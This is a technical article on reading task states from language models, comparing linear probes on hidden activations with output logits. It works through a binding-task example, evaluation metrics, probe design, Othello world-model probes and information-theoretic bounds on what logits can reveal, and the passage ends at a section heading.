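# Reading task state from a language model: activation probes compared with output logits

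## What is a task state, and how can it be read from a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. People use such models to answer questions, write code and run long jobs with software tools. The right output depends on facts about the current task, which may hold only briefly, such as which job belongs to whom, what value a variable has by line ten, or whether the last attempt worked. A *task state* is any such fact that someone outside the model can label. Researchers read task states mainly by looking at the probabilities the model gives its possible answers, or by training a small classifier, called a *probe*, on the numbers the network computes internally. The two methods sometimes disagree, and it is not obvious what to conclude from that.

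### One trial from start to finish

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) use a simple task in *Legible Failures*. For each trial, they draw eight entities from a pool of 47 nouns and eight "obligations" from a pool of 25 action words, pair them at random and list the pairs. If the entities were people and the obligations were jobs, the list might read "Anna: paint", "Omar: sweep", "Lena: count" and five more. The prompt then gives 64 random bits of filler and the line "The task for Omar is:", which the model should continue with "sweep". Because each trial has new pairs, the model can get the answer only from the prompt, not from anything it learned in training about people called Omar.

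Before the network processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, which are whole words or fragments of words. Ravulapalli and colleagues kept only the nouns and action words that a model's tokenizer turns into a single token, so each answer is one token long and a single prediction is enough to score the trial.

Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Pythia-1.4B, from a series of open models with public snapshots from throughout their training, has 24 layers. Each layer adds to the vector at every position, drawing partly on earlier positions in the text. The vector at one layer and one position is a *hidden state*, or activation. In the running trial, the relevant position is the last, at the end of "The task for Omar is:". By then the network has had access to the eight pairs and the name, and it predicts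 the next token from the hidden state there.

The prediction itself is a short calculation. After the last layer the network rescales the vector, and then it multiplies the result by the *output matrix*, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, write the step as

logit(v) = h · w(v)

where h is the final hidden state, w(v) is the row for token v, and the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The *logit* is the token's raw score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum over the whole vocabulary. If there were only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax never changes the order of the tokens. It also keeps differences intact on the log scale: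 the logit of "sweep" minus the logit of "paint" equals the log-probability of "sweep" minus the log-probability of "paint". This is handy, because some companies that sell access to a model hand out log-probabilities and not logits.

A language model's answer depends on its output matrix as well as its hidden state. He et al. gave a very early snapshot of Pythia-1B the words "The keys to the cabinet". With the snapshot's own output matrix, the wrong verb "is" scored higher than "are". When they multiplied the same hidden state by the output matrix from the end of training, "are" scored higher.

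### Stated, computed, and success or failure

In the trial about Omar, the prompt states the task state explicitly, with the word "sweep" next to the right name. The difficulty is keeping that pair together despite interference from seven other pairs and the filler. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives everyday versions of the problem, such as a coding agent that has to track which data belongs to which lock, or a planner that has to track which subtask belongs to which actor.

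Other task states are not in the prompt, so the model has to *compute* them. For example, if a program sets x to 3 and then adds 4, the resulting value, 7, does not appear in the program. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tests models on the state of boxes after a series of operations. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) use an ant that starts at the origin of a grid and moves, say, 3 units left and 2 units up, ending at (−3, 2). They also give models a list of premises and ask whether a conclusion follows, so the task state is either valid or invalid. Computed states are harder to study than stated ones because the prompt often includes an object's starting position, and a probe may read that instead of the current position.

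The last sort of label is whether an attempt succeeds or fails. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) studies agents, models that work through a task over many turns. It cuts each run after 1, 3, 5 or 10 turns, takes the 2,048 numbers of the hidden state at the last token, and trains a probe to predict from them how the run will end. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies a hidden state from a run in which the model wrote out its reasoning into a run in which the model answers at once. The label is whether the direct answer is then correct. Labels like these describe the model's own performance, and the outcome may not have happened yet when the researcher takes the reading. In the trial about Omar, which job is his is a stated task state, and whether the model will answer correctly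 is a label of success or failure.

### From the text inwards

Between the text on the screen and the middle of the network there are seven points at which a researcher can take a reading. For the running trial they are, from the outside in:

| Reading point | What it is in the running trial | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Whatever the model writes after "The task for Omar is:" | Text only |
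| Forced-choice answer | The job with the highest logit among the 25 in the pool | Log-probabilities of the jobs |
| Logit margin | The highest job logit minus the second highest | Log-probabilities of the jobs |
| Candidate logits | The logits of all 25 jobs | Log-probabilities of all 25 jobs |
| All logits | One score for every token in the vocabulary | Weights, or a server that returns every score |
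| Final hidden state | The vector just before the output matrix | Weights |
| Middle-layer hidden state | The vector at the same position, part of the way up the stack | Weights |

Free text and the forced-choice answer are often the same, but Villuri and colleagues found a case in which they differed widely. They asked Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, for a one-word verdict, YES or NO, on 1,200 logical conclusions. Its free text was right 84.8% of the time, and the forced choice between the two tokens was right 94.3% of the time. Most of the gap came from 113 replies that contained neither word, so anyone who scored only the text would have mistaken formatting failures for errors in logic.

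A forced choice also has a drawback, because its result depends on the list of candidates. With all 25 jobs on the list, a random guess is right 4% of the time. A random guess among only the eight jobs in the prompt is right 12.5% of the time, without any knowledge of who does what. Ravulapalli and colleagues compare all their results with this stricter figure, the *present-set baseline*, which is 1/K for K pairs.

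For a YES-or-NO question, the margin is the logit of YES minus the logit of NO. Its sign gives the forced-choice answer, and its size is extra information that the answer doesn't include. With 25 jobs there is no single natural margin, so Ravulapalli and colleagues treat the gap between the two highest logits as the model's confidence.

Each reading after the final hidden state is calculated only from an earlier reading, so information about the task state can be lost along the way but not added. This doesn't hold between the middle layers and the final hidden state, because later layers can still bring in information from other positions in the text. A middle-layer state at the end of the prompt may lack information that the final state has, or have information that the final state lacks. How much is lost between the hidden states and the logits depends a good deal on how many logits one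 keeps. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models that accept images whether a picture contained a certain object. For one of the models, probes on the best hidden state identified the object's colour with 85% accuracy, while probes on the top two logits reached 14%, where chance was 12%.

Which of these readings are possible depends on the researcher's access to the model. Fedzechkina and colleagues distinguish *white-box* access, where the user can see everything inside the model, from *grey-box* access, where the user sees only output logits. They report that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models expose the top 20 scores, and that vLLM, a common program for running open models, exposes any number. The pool contains 25 jobs, so a researcher who sees only 20 scores may find some candidates missing. Fedzechkina and colleagues simulated this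 situation and filled each gap with the lowest visible score, which is the highest value the missing score could have had.

For the newest commercial models, even this much is uncertain. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* lists an option that returns the log-probabilities of output tokens, but warns that support for its options can differ between models, "particularly for newer reasoning models". The page also describes a setting that can add as much as 100 to the logit of any token the user specifies before the model picks one. Where a model accepts this setting, adding the same large number to the logits of all 25 jobs should force a choice among them, even if log-probabilities are unavailable. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report that some models in the GPT-5 series rejected requests for log-probabilities, while others returned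 them for the chosen token but gave an error or an empty list when asked for the alternatives. Forum posts are weak evidence, and the behaviour may have changed since.

Reading hidden states requires access to the model's weights, which is one reason research on probes relies so heavily on open models, most of them small. The 16 models in *Legible Failures* have between 410 million and 14 billion parameters.

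### Ranking well and answering badly

Researchers score these readings with two measures that are often confused. *Accuracy* is the share of cases in which the answer is right. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a ranking no better than chance gives 0.5.

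Suppose a model judges whether four conclusions are valid. Its YES-minus-NO margins are 7 and 5 for the two valid conclusions, and 4 and 2 for the two invalid ones. All four margins are above zero, so the model answers YES every time and its accuracy is 50%, which is chance. But the AUROC is 1, because both valid conclusions score higher than both invalid ones. The model gets the invalid ones wrong only because its threshold for answering YES is zero. A threshold of 4.5 would make all four answers correct.

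Villuri and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller relative of the 8B model, answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions, although exactly half were valid. Its margin had an AUROC of 0.887, which means it correctly ordered about 319,000 of the 360,000 possible pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and even the conclusions with the lowest margins got a YES. Adding the same constant to every margin can change every answer, but it doesn't change the order of the margins, so AUROC cannot detect this kind of shift.

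When one outcome is rare, accuracy can overstate how well a probe works. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a copied hidden state corrected the direct answer in only 17% of cases on average for Llama 3.1 8B. A probe that always predicted failure would be 83% accurate, but its AUROC would be 0.5, which is chance level, so the paper reports AUROC.

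AUROC in this form needs a label with two values. It works well for the question of whether the model's answer will be right, but accuracy is simpler for the question of which job is Omar's. A probe's AUROC should not be compared with the accuracy of a model's answers. On the 1,200 conclusions, a probe on the 0.6B model reached an AUROC of 0.964, which looks far better than an accuracy of 50%, but the margin's AUROC was 0.887.

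### When the probe is right and the answer is wrong

If the model answers "paint" for Omar but a probe on the hidden state at the same position gives the correct answer, "sweep", Ravulapalli and colleagues call this a *legible failure*. Across the 14 models that made enough errors to measure, the median probe identified the right job on 29% of the trials the model got wrong, compared with a present-set baseline of 12.5%. In the terms of He and colleagues, information is *available* when a linear probe can decode it from the hidden state, and *natively expressed* when the model's output matrix scores the right answer above the alternatives. In this example, Omar's job is available but not natively expressed.

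A probe that beats the model's answer may not reveal much about the inside of the model. "Sweep" may have had the second-highest logit, just behind "paint", in which case anyone with log-probabilities could have found a strong hint of the correct pairing without a probe. Or the hidden state may have held the pairing while the logits did not carry it in any usable form, and then only access to the inside would help. These two cases call for very different remedies, and we can't tell which one we have just from the probe beating the answer.

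Another concern is that the probe was trained on 400 labelled examples of exactly this task, while the model was not. A classifier trained on labels will use any cue that correlates with the right job, whether or not the network uses it. Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore interpret a probe that beats chance on the model's errors as evidence that this particular classifier can recover information connected with the pairing. In their view, the result does not show that the logits lack the information or explain why the model chose the wrong job.

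The model's answer is therefore a weak baseline for a probe. A stronger baseline is a second classifier trained on the same labels and trials, but with only the candidate logits as input. If it identifies Omar's job as often as the probe does, reading the activations added nothing on that task. If the probe is still more accurate, that is a reason to read the activations, although it doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe found.

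## How is a probe for task state built?

To build a probe, a researcher needs a set of hidden states, each labeled with the task state at that moment. Most of the effort goes into producing these labeled examples and deciding where in the network to read. The probe itself is usually a logistic regression classifier.

### The recipe, on the trial about Omar

Ravulapalli and colleagues generated 600 trials like Omar's for each run. A program drew the pairs, so the right answers were available without hand labeling. They ran the model on each trial without changing its weights and saved every layer's hidden state at the final token. For Pythia-1.4B, this gives 24 vectors of 2,048 numbers per trial. They then shuffled the trials and used 200 to fit the probes, 200 to choose a layer and 200 for the final result.

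The next step is to *standardise* the vectors by subtracting each position's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all 2,048 positions have a similar scale. The average and standard deviation should come from the fitting trials alone, because otherwise information about the test trials leaks into the probe.

For a task state with two values, such as whether a door is open, logistic regression gives a probability:

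p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the standardised hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. Suppose h has two entries, (1.2, −0.4), with w = (2, 1) and b = −0.5. The score is 2 × 1.2 + 1 × (−0.4) − 0.5 = 1.5. The sigmoid turns this into p = 0.82, so the probe predicts "open" with a probability of 82%.

Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that make this loss as small as possible:

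L(w, b) = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

The sum runs over the fitting trials, and y is 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is closed. In the example, the trial adds 0.20 to the loss if the door is open and 1.70 if it is closed. A wrong prediction adds more to the loss the more confident it is. The last term penalizes large weights, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

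The penalty matters because the vectors are so long. With 200 trials and 2,048 numbers per trial, a linear classifier can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even random ones. Without a penalty, the weights would then grow without limit, since larger weights keep pushing the probabilities closer to 0 and 1. Ravulapalli and colleagues used the software library scikit-learn with C = 0.5. C is the inverse of λ, so λ = 2 in the formula above.

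Omar could have any of 25 jobs, so his case needs the *multinomial* form, which has one list of weights per job:

p(k) = exp(w_k · h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h + b_j)

The loss for a trial is now −log p of the correct job, plus the same kind of penalty. For Pythia-1.4B, the probe has 25 × 2,048 weights and 25 constants, or 51,225 adjustable numbers. The calculation is almost the same as the model's output step, but the probe's weights are learned from labelled examples of this one task, and its input can come from any layer.

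To choose the layer, Ravulapalli and colleagues fitted a probe at each one and took the layer with the highest accuracy on the second set of 200 trials. They then refitted that probe on the first 400 trials and tested it on the 200 they had not used. Choosing the layer on the test trials would have made the result too high, because one of 24 probes is likely to do well there by luck. For Pythia-1.4B, three runs with different random seeds gave layers 12, 11 and 12. Across all models, the chosen layers were between 49% and 92% of the way up the stack, so there is no standard depth to use instead.

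### Which tokens to read

The final token suits the trial about Omar, but in a long document the useful evidence may be somewhere in the middle, and researchers then often combine the hidden states of many tokens. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes such probes as a pooling function, which turns many vectors into one, followed by a readout, which is typically linear. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares several versions. With T tokens and hidden states h_1 to h_T, the main ones are:

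| Probe | Score |
|---|---|
| Last token | w · h_T |
| Mean | The average of w · h_t over all tokens |
| Max | The largest w · h_t |
| Max of rolling means | The largest average over any run of neighbouring tokens of a fixed length |
| Attention | The sum of a_t (v · h_t), where the a_t are the softmax of q · h_t over all tokens |

If four tokens have scores of 0, 0, 6 and 0, the last-token score is 0, the mean is 1.5, the max is 6, and the max of rolling means over two tokens is 3. The attention probe learns one list of weights, q, that determines how much each token counts, and another, v, that determines what to read from it.

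No version of the probe is best on every dataset. EleutherAI, the research group behind the Pythia models, tested mean, last-token and attention probes on two collections of text-classification datasets, using two small Gemma models. Mean probes generally beat last-token probes on one collection and lost to them on the other. Attention probes with eight sets of weights mostly beat mean probes, but they were not clearly better than last-token probes on that second collection. An attention probe can imitate a last-token probe by putting all its weight on the final token, but it has to learn to do so from a limited number of examples.

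That extra learning can make a probe perform worse. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention probes trained on unbalanced classes did consistently worse than linear probes on the mean. Balancing the classes and strengthening the weight penalty narrowed the gap on long texts but did not close it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long inputs. Its remedy is to take the single highest-scoring token instead of a weighted average.

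It also matters whether the probe was trained on the tokens it will later be applied to. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits a probe at the last token, then applies it to every token in the text and takes the highest score. In every case, this did worse than using the last token alone. The probe was never fitted on the other tokens, so the result does not show that pooling itself is bad.

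Most of this evidence comes from classifying whole texts or detecting harmful content, and it may not carry over to task states. A task state usually belongs to a particular object at a particular time, so the researcher has a better idea of where to look.

### A state with several parts

Some task states have several parts. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied an agent in a grid world where the state consists of the agent's position, whether it has a key and whether a door is open. They trained a separate probe for each part and multiplied the probes' probabilities. Some combinations can't occur in the game, so they set the probabilities of those to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1.

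In a simpler, hypothetical game, the door can be open only if the agent has the key. One probe gives a probability of 0.7 that the agent has the key, and another gives 0.6 that the door is open. Multiplying these gives 0.42 for key and open door, 0.28 for key and closed door, 0.18 for no key and open door, and 0.12 for no key and closed door. The third combination is impossible, so removing it leaves a total of 0.82. Dividing the other three by 0.82 gives 0.51, 0.34 and 0.15, in the same order.

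Multiplying the probes' probabilities assumes that the parts of the task state are independent given the model's hidden state, which may be wrong. If the probes tend to make mistakes on the same trials, the combined probabilities will be off, and removing impossible states corrects only part of the error. But separate probes can predict a state that was absent from the training data if each of its parts appeared there. Okcu and colleagues tested their probes on such states, which a single classifier over the grid's 142 possible states could not have learned to predict.

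*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a different kind of probe on a similar grid. The probe receives the hidden state and the coordinates of one square, and predicts whether that square contains the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Running it on every square produces a map. The study trained both linear probes and small neural networks. If the coordinates are simply appended to the hidden state, a linear probe adds a contribution from the hidden state to a contribution from the square. The hidden state can then make "agent" more likely than "empty" on every square at once, but it can't favour one square over another. A small neural network can, because it can make the effect of the hidden state depend on the square.

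### Thermometers and beakers

Alain and Bengio (2016) popularized this kind of probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a softmax(Wh + b) classifier to each layer of image classification networks to predict the image's category. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, which measure it without affecting it. They also pointed out that fitting such a classifier is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

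In ResNet-50, a network with many layers, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. Part of this drop may be due to the growing number of features, because Alain and Bengio condensed each layer to one number per channel, and the number of channels rises from 3 at the input to 2,048 at the end. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six successive blocks that all had 1,024 channels.

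Alain and Bengio explain this result by saying that a linear probe measures how easy information is to use, since later layers can't contain more information about a picture than the picture itself. A person can easily see a lion in a photograph, but not in a printout of the same file's bytes. They also found that the layers of an untrained network, with random weights, cut the probe error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. A probe can therefore do well on a network that has learned nothing, so later researchers often compare against an untrained one.

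Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, applied the idea to task states that change during a text. They used BART and T5, two models in which an encoder reads the whole text before a decoder writes a reply. One of their datasets, Alchemy, begins with the contents of several beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green") and continues with human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix them. They trained the models further to predict the next instruction, froze them, and tested whether a probe could recover what was in each beaker at the end.

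Li, Nye and Andreas ran every candidate fact, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", through the same encoder as the text and averaged the result into one vector. They also averaged the hidden states of the words that describe the beaker at the start of the text. The probe applies a linear map to the beaker's vector and picks the fact whose vector has the largest dot product with the result. It can read from the start of the text because the encoder's hidden states there can depend on later instructions. In a model like Pythia, which processes text only from left to right, those hidden states can't depend on later instructions, so the probe has to read hidden states after the last change to the beaker.

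Their second dataset, TextWorld, consists of text adventures with rooms, keys and containers. There the probe labels each fact as true, false or unknown, because the player may not have explored everything. The results for BART were:

| Model under the probe | Alchemy: beakers right | Alchemy: all beakers right | TextWorld: all facts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained and trained on the task | 75.0% | 7.6% | 48.7% |
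| Pretrained only | 69.3% | 1.1% | 23.2% |
| Trained on the task only | 62.8% | 1.5% | 14.4% |
| Untrained | 64.9% | 0.4% | 11.3% |
| No probe: assume nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 9.7% |

For the two models without pretraining, the figures are the best from several configurations. T5 did somewhat better than BART, with 14.3% of complete states correct in Alchemy and 53.8% in TextWorld.

Pretraining on general text clearly helped. In TextWorld, training on the task alone added only 3 points to the result for an untrained network, while pretraining alone added 12 and the two together added 37. The 75% for single beakers is only about 12 points above the 62.7% that comes from assuming nothing had changed. The probe was wrong on 13.3% of the beakers that the instructions left unchanged and on 44.6% of those they changed. The unchanged beakers were easier because the probe was reading from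 the words that state the original contents.

Li, Nye and Andreas also tested the probe on activations from different words in the text. In Alchemy, it worked well only on words describing the beaker whose contents it was predicting, and best on the colour words. On words about any other beaker, it did barely better than always guessing the most frequent final contents. In TextWorld, using mentions of an unrelated object lowered the score by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

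### Mine and yours

A linear probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels, as happened in a study of the board game Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model from scratch on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of squares such as "F4", without the board or the rules. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

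To find out whether the model kept track of the board, they trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The error of linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. They then tried a small neural network with one hidden layer:

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ h))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the probe combine features in ways a linear probe can't. The probe's error fell to 1.7% at the best layer but stayed at about 25% on an untrained network. Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

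In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. A linear probe on the same model then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with at most 75.0% with the colour labels.

Let m be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black when m × t = +1, that is, when it is mine on Black's turn or yours on White's. Even if the hidden state contains both m and t, no weighted sum of them can separate black from white, because the colour depends on their product. A network with a hidden layer can learn this product. The labels "mine" and "yours" don't require it, because they depend only on m.

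*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same thing, with accuracy rising from 90.8% at the lowest layer to 99.5% at the highest. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labels. A failed probe therefore shows only that one kind of classifier could not recover one set of labels, and the model may still contain the information in another form.

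### When the probe does the work itself

A powerful probe may avoid such failures, but it can also learn to solve the task itself. When a program sets x to 3 and then adds 4, the hidden state may contain the 3 and the 4 but not the 7. With enough labelled examples, the probe could learn to add the two numbers, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the language model had computed the sum.

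*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% and a small neural network 97.3%. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can only memorise. The linear probe scored 71.2% on the random labels and the neural network 92.8%. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 reduced its score on the random labels to 80.6% but left its part-of-speech score almost unchanged. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still gives this as a reason to be careful with high probe accuracy.

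It can be hard to tell whether a probe reads the state from a model's activations or works it out itself. When Li, Nye and Andreas replaced their linear probe with a full BART decoder, the share of completely correct states in Alchemy, a task about the contents of beakers, rose from 7.55% to 53.5%. They suggested that the encoder might hold some of the state in a non-linear form. The decoder may also have worked out the contents itself, since the encoded text includes the starting contents and all the instructions. It got 0% with an untrained encoder, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because an untrained encoder may also make the instructions hard to read.

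Linear probes are less likely than nonlinear ones to compute the answer themselves, but they still can. The final position of an ant on a grid is the sum of its moves. If the hidden state stored each move separately, a linear probe that predicts a number could add them up, even if the model had never worked out the position. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had the same problem with Othello, because whether a square is occupied depends linearly on the list of moves. They therefore had their probes also predict the colour of the disc, which depends on all the flips since it was placed.

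## Can activations hold more about the task state than the logits do?

The final hidden state can hold more about the task state than the logits of the candidate answers do, but it can't hold less, because the network calculates those logits from it. When a probe is more accurate than the model's answer, the gap in accuracy doesn't measure how much more the hidden state holds.

### What each step can lose

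Ravulapalli and Chadha define four quantities. Z is the task state, for example Omar's job. R is the final hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the output matrix. S is the list of logits for the 25 candidate jobs, and Ẑ is the job with the highest logit.

The *conditional entropy* H(Z | X) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once someone has seen X:

H(Z | X) = −E[log₂ p(Z | X)]

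E is the average over trials, and p is the true probability. Suppose a door is open in half of all trials. If X is unrelated to the door, the conditional entropy is 1 bit. If X always makes one of the two states 90% likely, it is 0.47 bits, and if X determines the state, it is 0. Conditional entropy is the lowest average log loss that any predictor of Z from X could reach. Training a probe minimises the same loss on a sample, plus the penalty on large weights.

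For the four quantities,

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

The first half follows from two facts. Extra information can't raise the average uncertainty, so H(Z | R, S) ≤ H(Z | S). S is a fixed function of R, so learning S adds nothing once R is known, and H(Z | R, S) = H(Z | R). The second half follows in the same way, because Ẑ is a fixed function of S. Both halves are cases of the *data processing inequality*, the result that a calculation on data can't add information about anything outside the data.

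The conditional mutual information I(Z; R | S) = H(Z | S) − H(Z | R) is the information about Omar's job that is in the hidden state but not in the 25 logits. The difference H(Z | Ẑ) − H(Z | S) is the information lost by keeping only the top-scoring job and discarding the scores, including which job came second and by how much. H(Z | R) is the uncertainty that would remain even if the final hidden state were read perfectly.

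### Two models with the same errors

Ravulapalli and Chadha give a small counterexample to the common inference that activations hold more than the logits if a probe is right where the model's answer is wrong. Let Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the activation R equal Z, and let the logits for answers 0 and 1 be (0, Z − 2). The logits are then (0, −2) when Z is 0 and (0, −1) when Z is 1. The first logit is always larger, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on R is right on all of those errors, but a threshold of −1.5 on the second logit also recovers Z exactly. The model gives answer 1 a probability of about 27% when Z is 1 and 12% when Z is 0.

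Now compare a second model whose hidden state also equals Z, but whose logits are (0, −2) in every trial:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Logits when Z = 0 | (0, −2) | (0, −2) |
| Logits when Z = 1 | (0, −1) | (0, −2) |
| Model's answer | Always 0 | Always 0 |
| Probe accuracy on errors | 100% | 100% |
| H(Z \| R) | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| H(Z \| S) | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| H(Z \| Ẑ) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

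Comparing only the probe with the answer gives identical results for the two models, even though the first model's logits lost no information about the task state and the second model's logits lost all of it.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe on the final layer and tested it on trials where the model had chosen the wrong candidate. In one condition the probe was right 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate, which the paper takes as support for the view that the correct value was "present but not used". The paper also uses Fano's inequality, a standard bound, to convert accuracies into amounts of information. It gives at least 0.45 nats for the model's answers and about 2.32 nats for the probe (a nat is 1.44 bits), but calls the probe's figure a proxy because it comes from error trials only. These figures cover the two ends of the chain, R and Ẑ. There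 is no figure for the middle term, S, so the result is compatible with either model in the table.

A classifier trained on the candidate logits, the stronger baseline described earlier, can supply the missing term. Ravulapalli and Chadha compare its log loss with that of a decoder of R. If the decoder of R reproducibly had lower log loss, that would suggest that the candidate logits lost some information about the task state, provided that both decoders were flexible enough and had enough training data.

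### What all the logits together contain

The 25 job logits are a tiny part of what the output matrix produces. For the whole vocabulary, the calculation is

ℓ = W h

where h is the final hidden state with d numbers, W is the output matrix with one row per token and d columns, and ℓ is the full list of logits. Suppose W has *full column rank*, which means that every change to h changes at least one logit. If two hidden states h and h′ gave the same logits, then W(h − h′) would be zero, and h and h′ would have to be equal. So the full logits determine the hidden state, and there is a formula for it:

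h = (WᵀW)⁻¹ Wᵀ ℓ

A model with hidden size d = 2 and three tokens could have the unembedding rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The hidden state (3, 2) would then give logits of 3, 2 and 5. The first two logits are the hidden state's coordinates, and the third is their sum, so it adds no information. If the third token were the only candidate, its logit of 5 would not identify the hidden state, because (3, 2), (4, 1) and infinitely many others all give 5.

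Any linear probe on the final hidden state has an equivalent linear classifier on the full logits. If the probe's score is w · h, then the weights a = W(WᵀW)⁻¹w give exactly the same score from the logits, as a · ℓ. With only a few hundred examples, this classifier is harder to learn than the probe, because it has one input for every token in the vocabulary.

Two groups of researchers studying how much commercial models reveal through their outputs have in effect tested whether real output matrices have full column rank. If W has d columns, the logit vectors for any number of prompts can point in at most d independent directions, and they can reach d only if W has full column rank. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, collected outputs for more than d prompts and calculated their singular values, which measure how far the outputs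 spread in each independent direction. For Pythia models with hidden states of 512 to 1,024 numbers, the singular values dropped almost to zero immediately after the d-th.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, estimated the size of the hidden state in the same way for six open models:

| Model | True size | Estimate from logits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
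| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The exception is GPT-2 Small, whose final hidden states seemed to use only 757 directions. When Carlini and colleagues ran the model at higher numerical precision, all 768 appeared, though about a dozen were very weak. Recovery is therefore exact in theory, but in practice rounding can erase whatever lies in the weakest directions. Carlini and colleagues also point out that recovery normally needs the logits of only slightly more than d tokens, not the whole vocabulary. For Pythia-1.4B, that is a little over 2,048 tokens.

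Log-probabilities are nearly as good as logits for recovering the hidden state. They lose only a constant shared by all the logits, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Finlayson and colleagues remove this constant by subtracting the average log-probability from each one. The hidden state can still be recovered unless some change to it would raise every logit by the same amount.

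The recovered vector is the hidden state after the network has rescaled it. Most models rescale with LayerNorm or RMSNorm, both of which discard the vector's overall length. For example, RMSNorm returns practically the same result for (3, 4) and (6, 8). *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes how the rescaled hidden states lie on a sphere, which the output matrix turns into an ellipsoid of logits. If a task state showed up only in the vector's length before rescaling, a probe could find it there, but no classifier could find it in the logits. Comparisons of probes and logits therefore need to account for whether the software saves the "final" hidden state before or after rescaling.

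With 25 candidate logits and a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, the hidden state can change in at least 2,023 independent directions without affecting any of those logits. We can't determine from linear algebra whether those directions hold any information about Omar's job, so we have to measure it.

Fedzechkina and colleagues made such a measurement with their questions about pictures, although for facts that the YES-or-NO answer didn't need. These are their results for Qwen3-VL-8B, with linear probes throughout:

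| Input to the probe | Colour of the object | Place of the object on a 3 × 3 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 12% | 11% |
| Top 2 logits | 14% | 11% |
| All spellings of yes and no (about 10 to 13 logits) | 36% | 13% |
| As many logits as the model has layers (about 30 to 40) | 84% | 18% |
| 15 times as many | 85% | 35% |
| Best hidden state | 85% | 37% |

A few dozen logits were enough to recover the colour, which the question sometimes mentioned, but the position needed several hundred. With only the top 20 logits visible, accuracy for the colour never exceeded 48%. The logits can therefore contain almost nothing or nearly everything about the same fact, depending on how many one reads.

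### Why a middle layer can be easier to read

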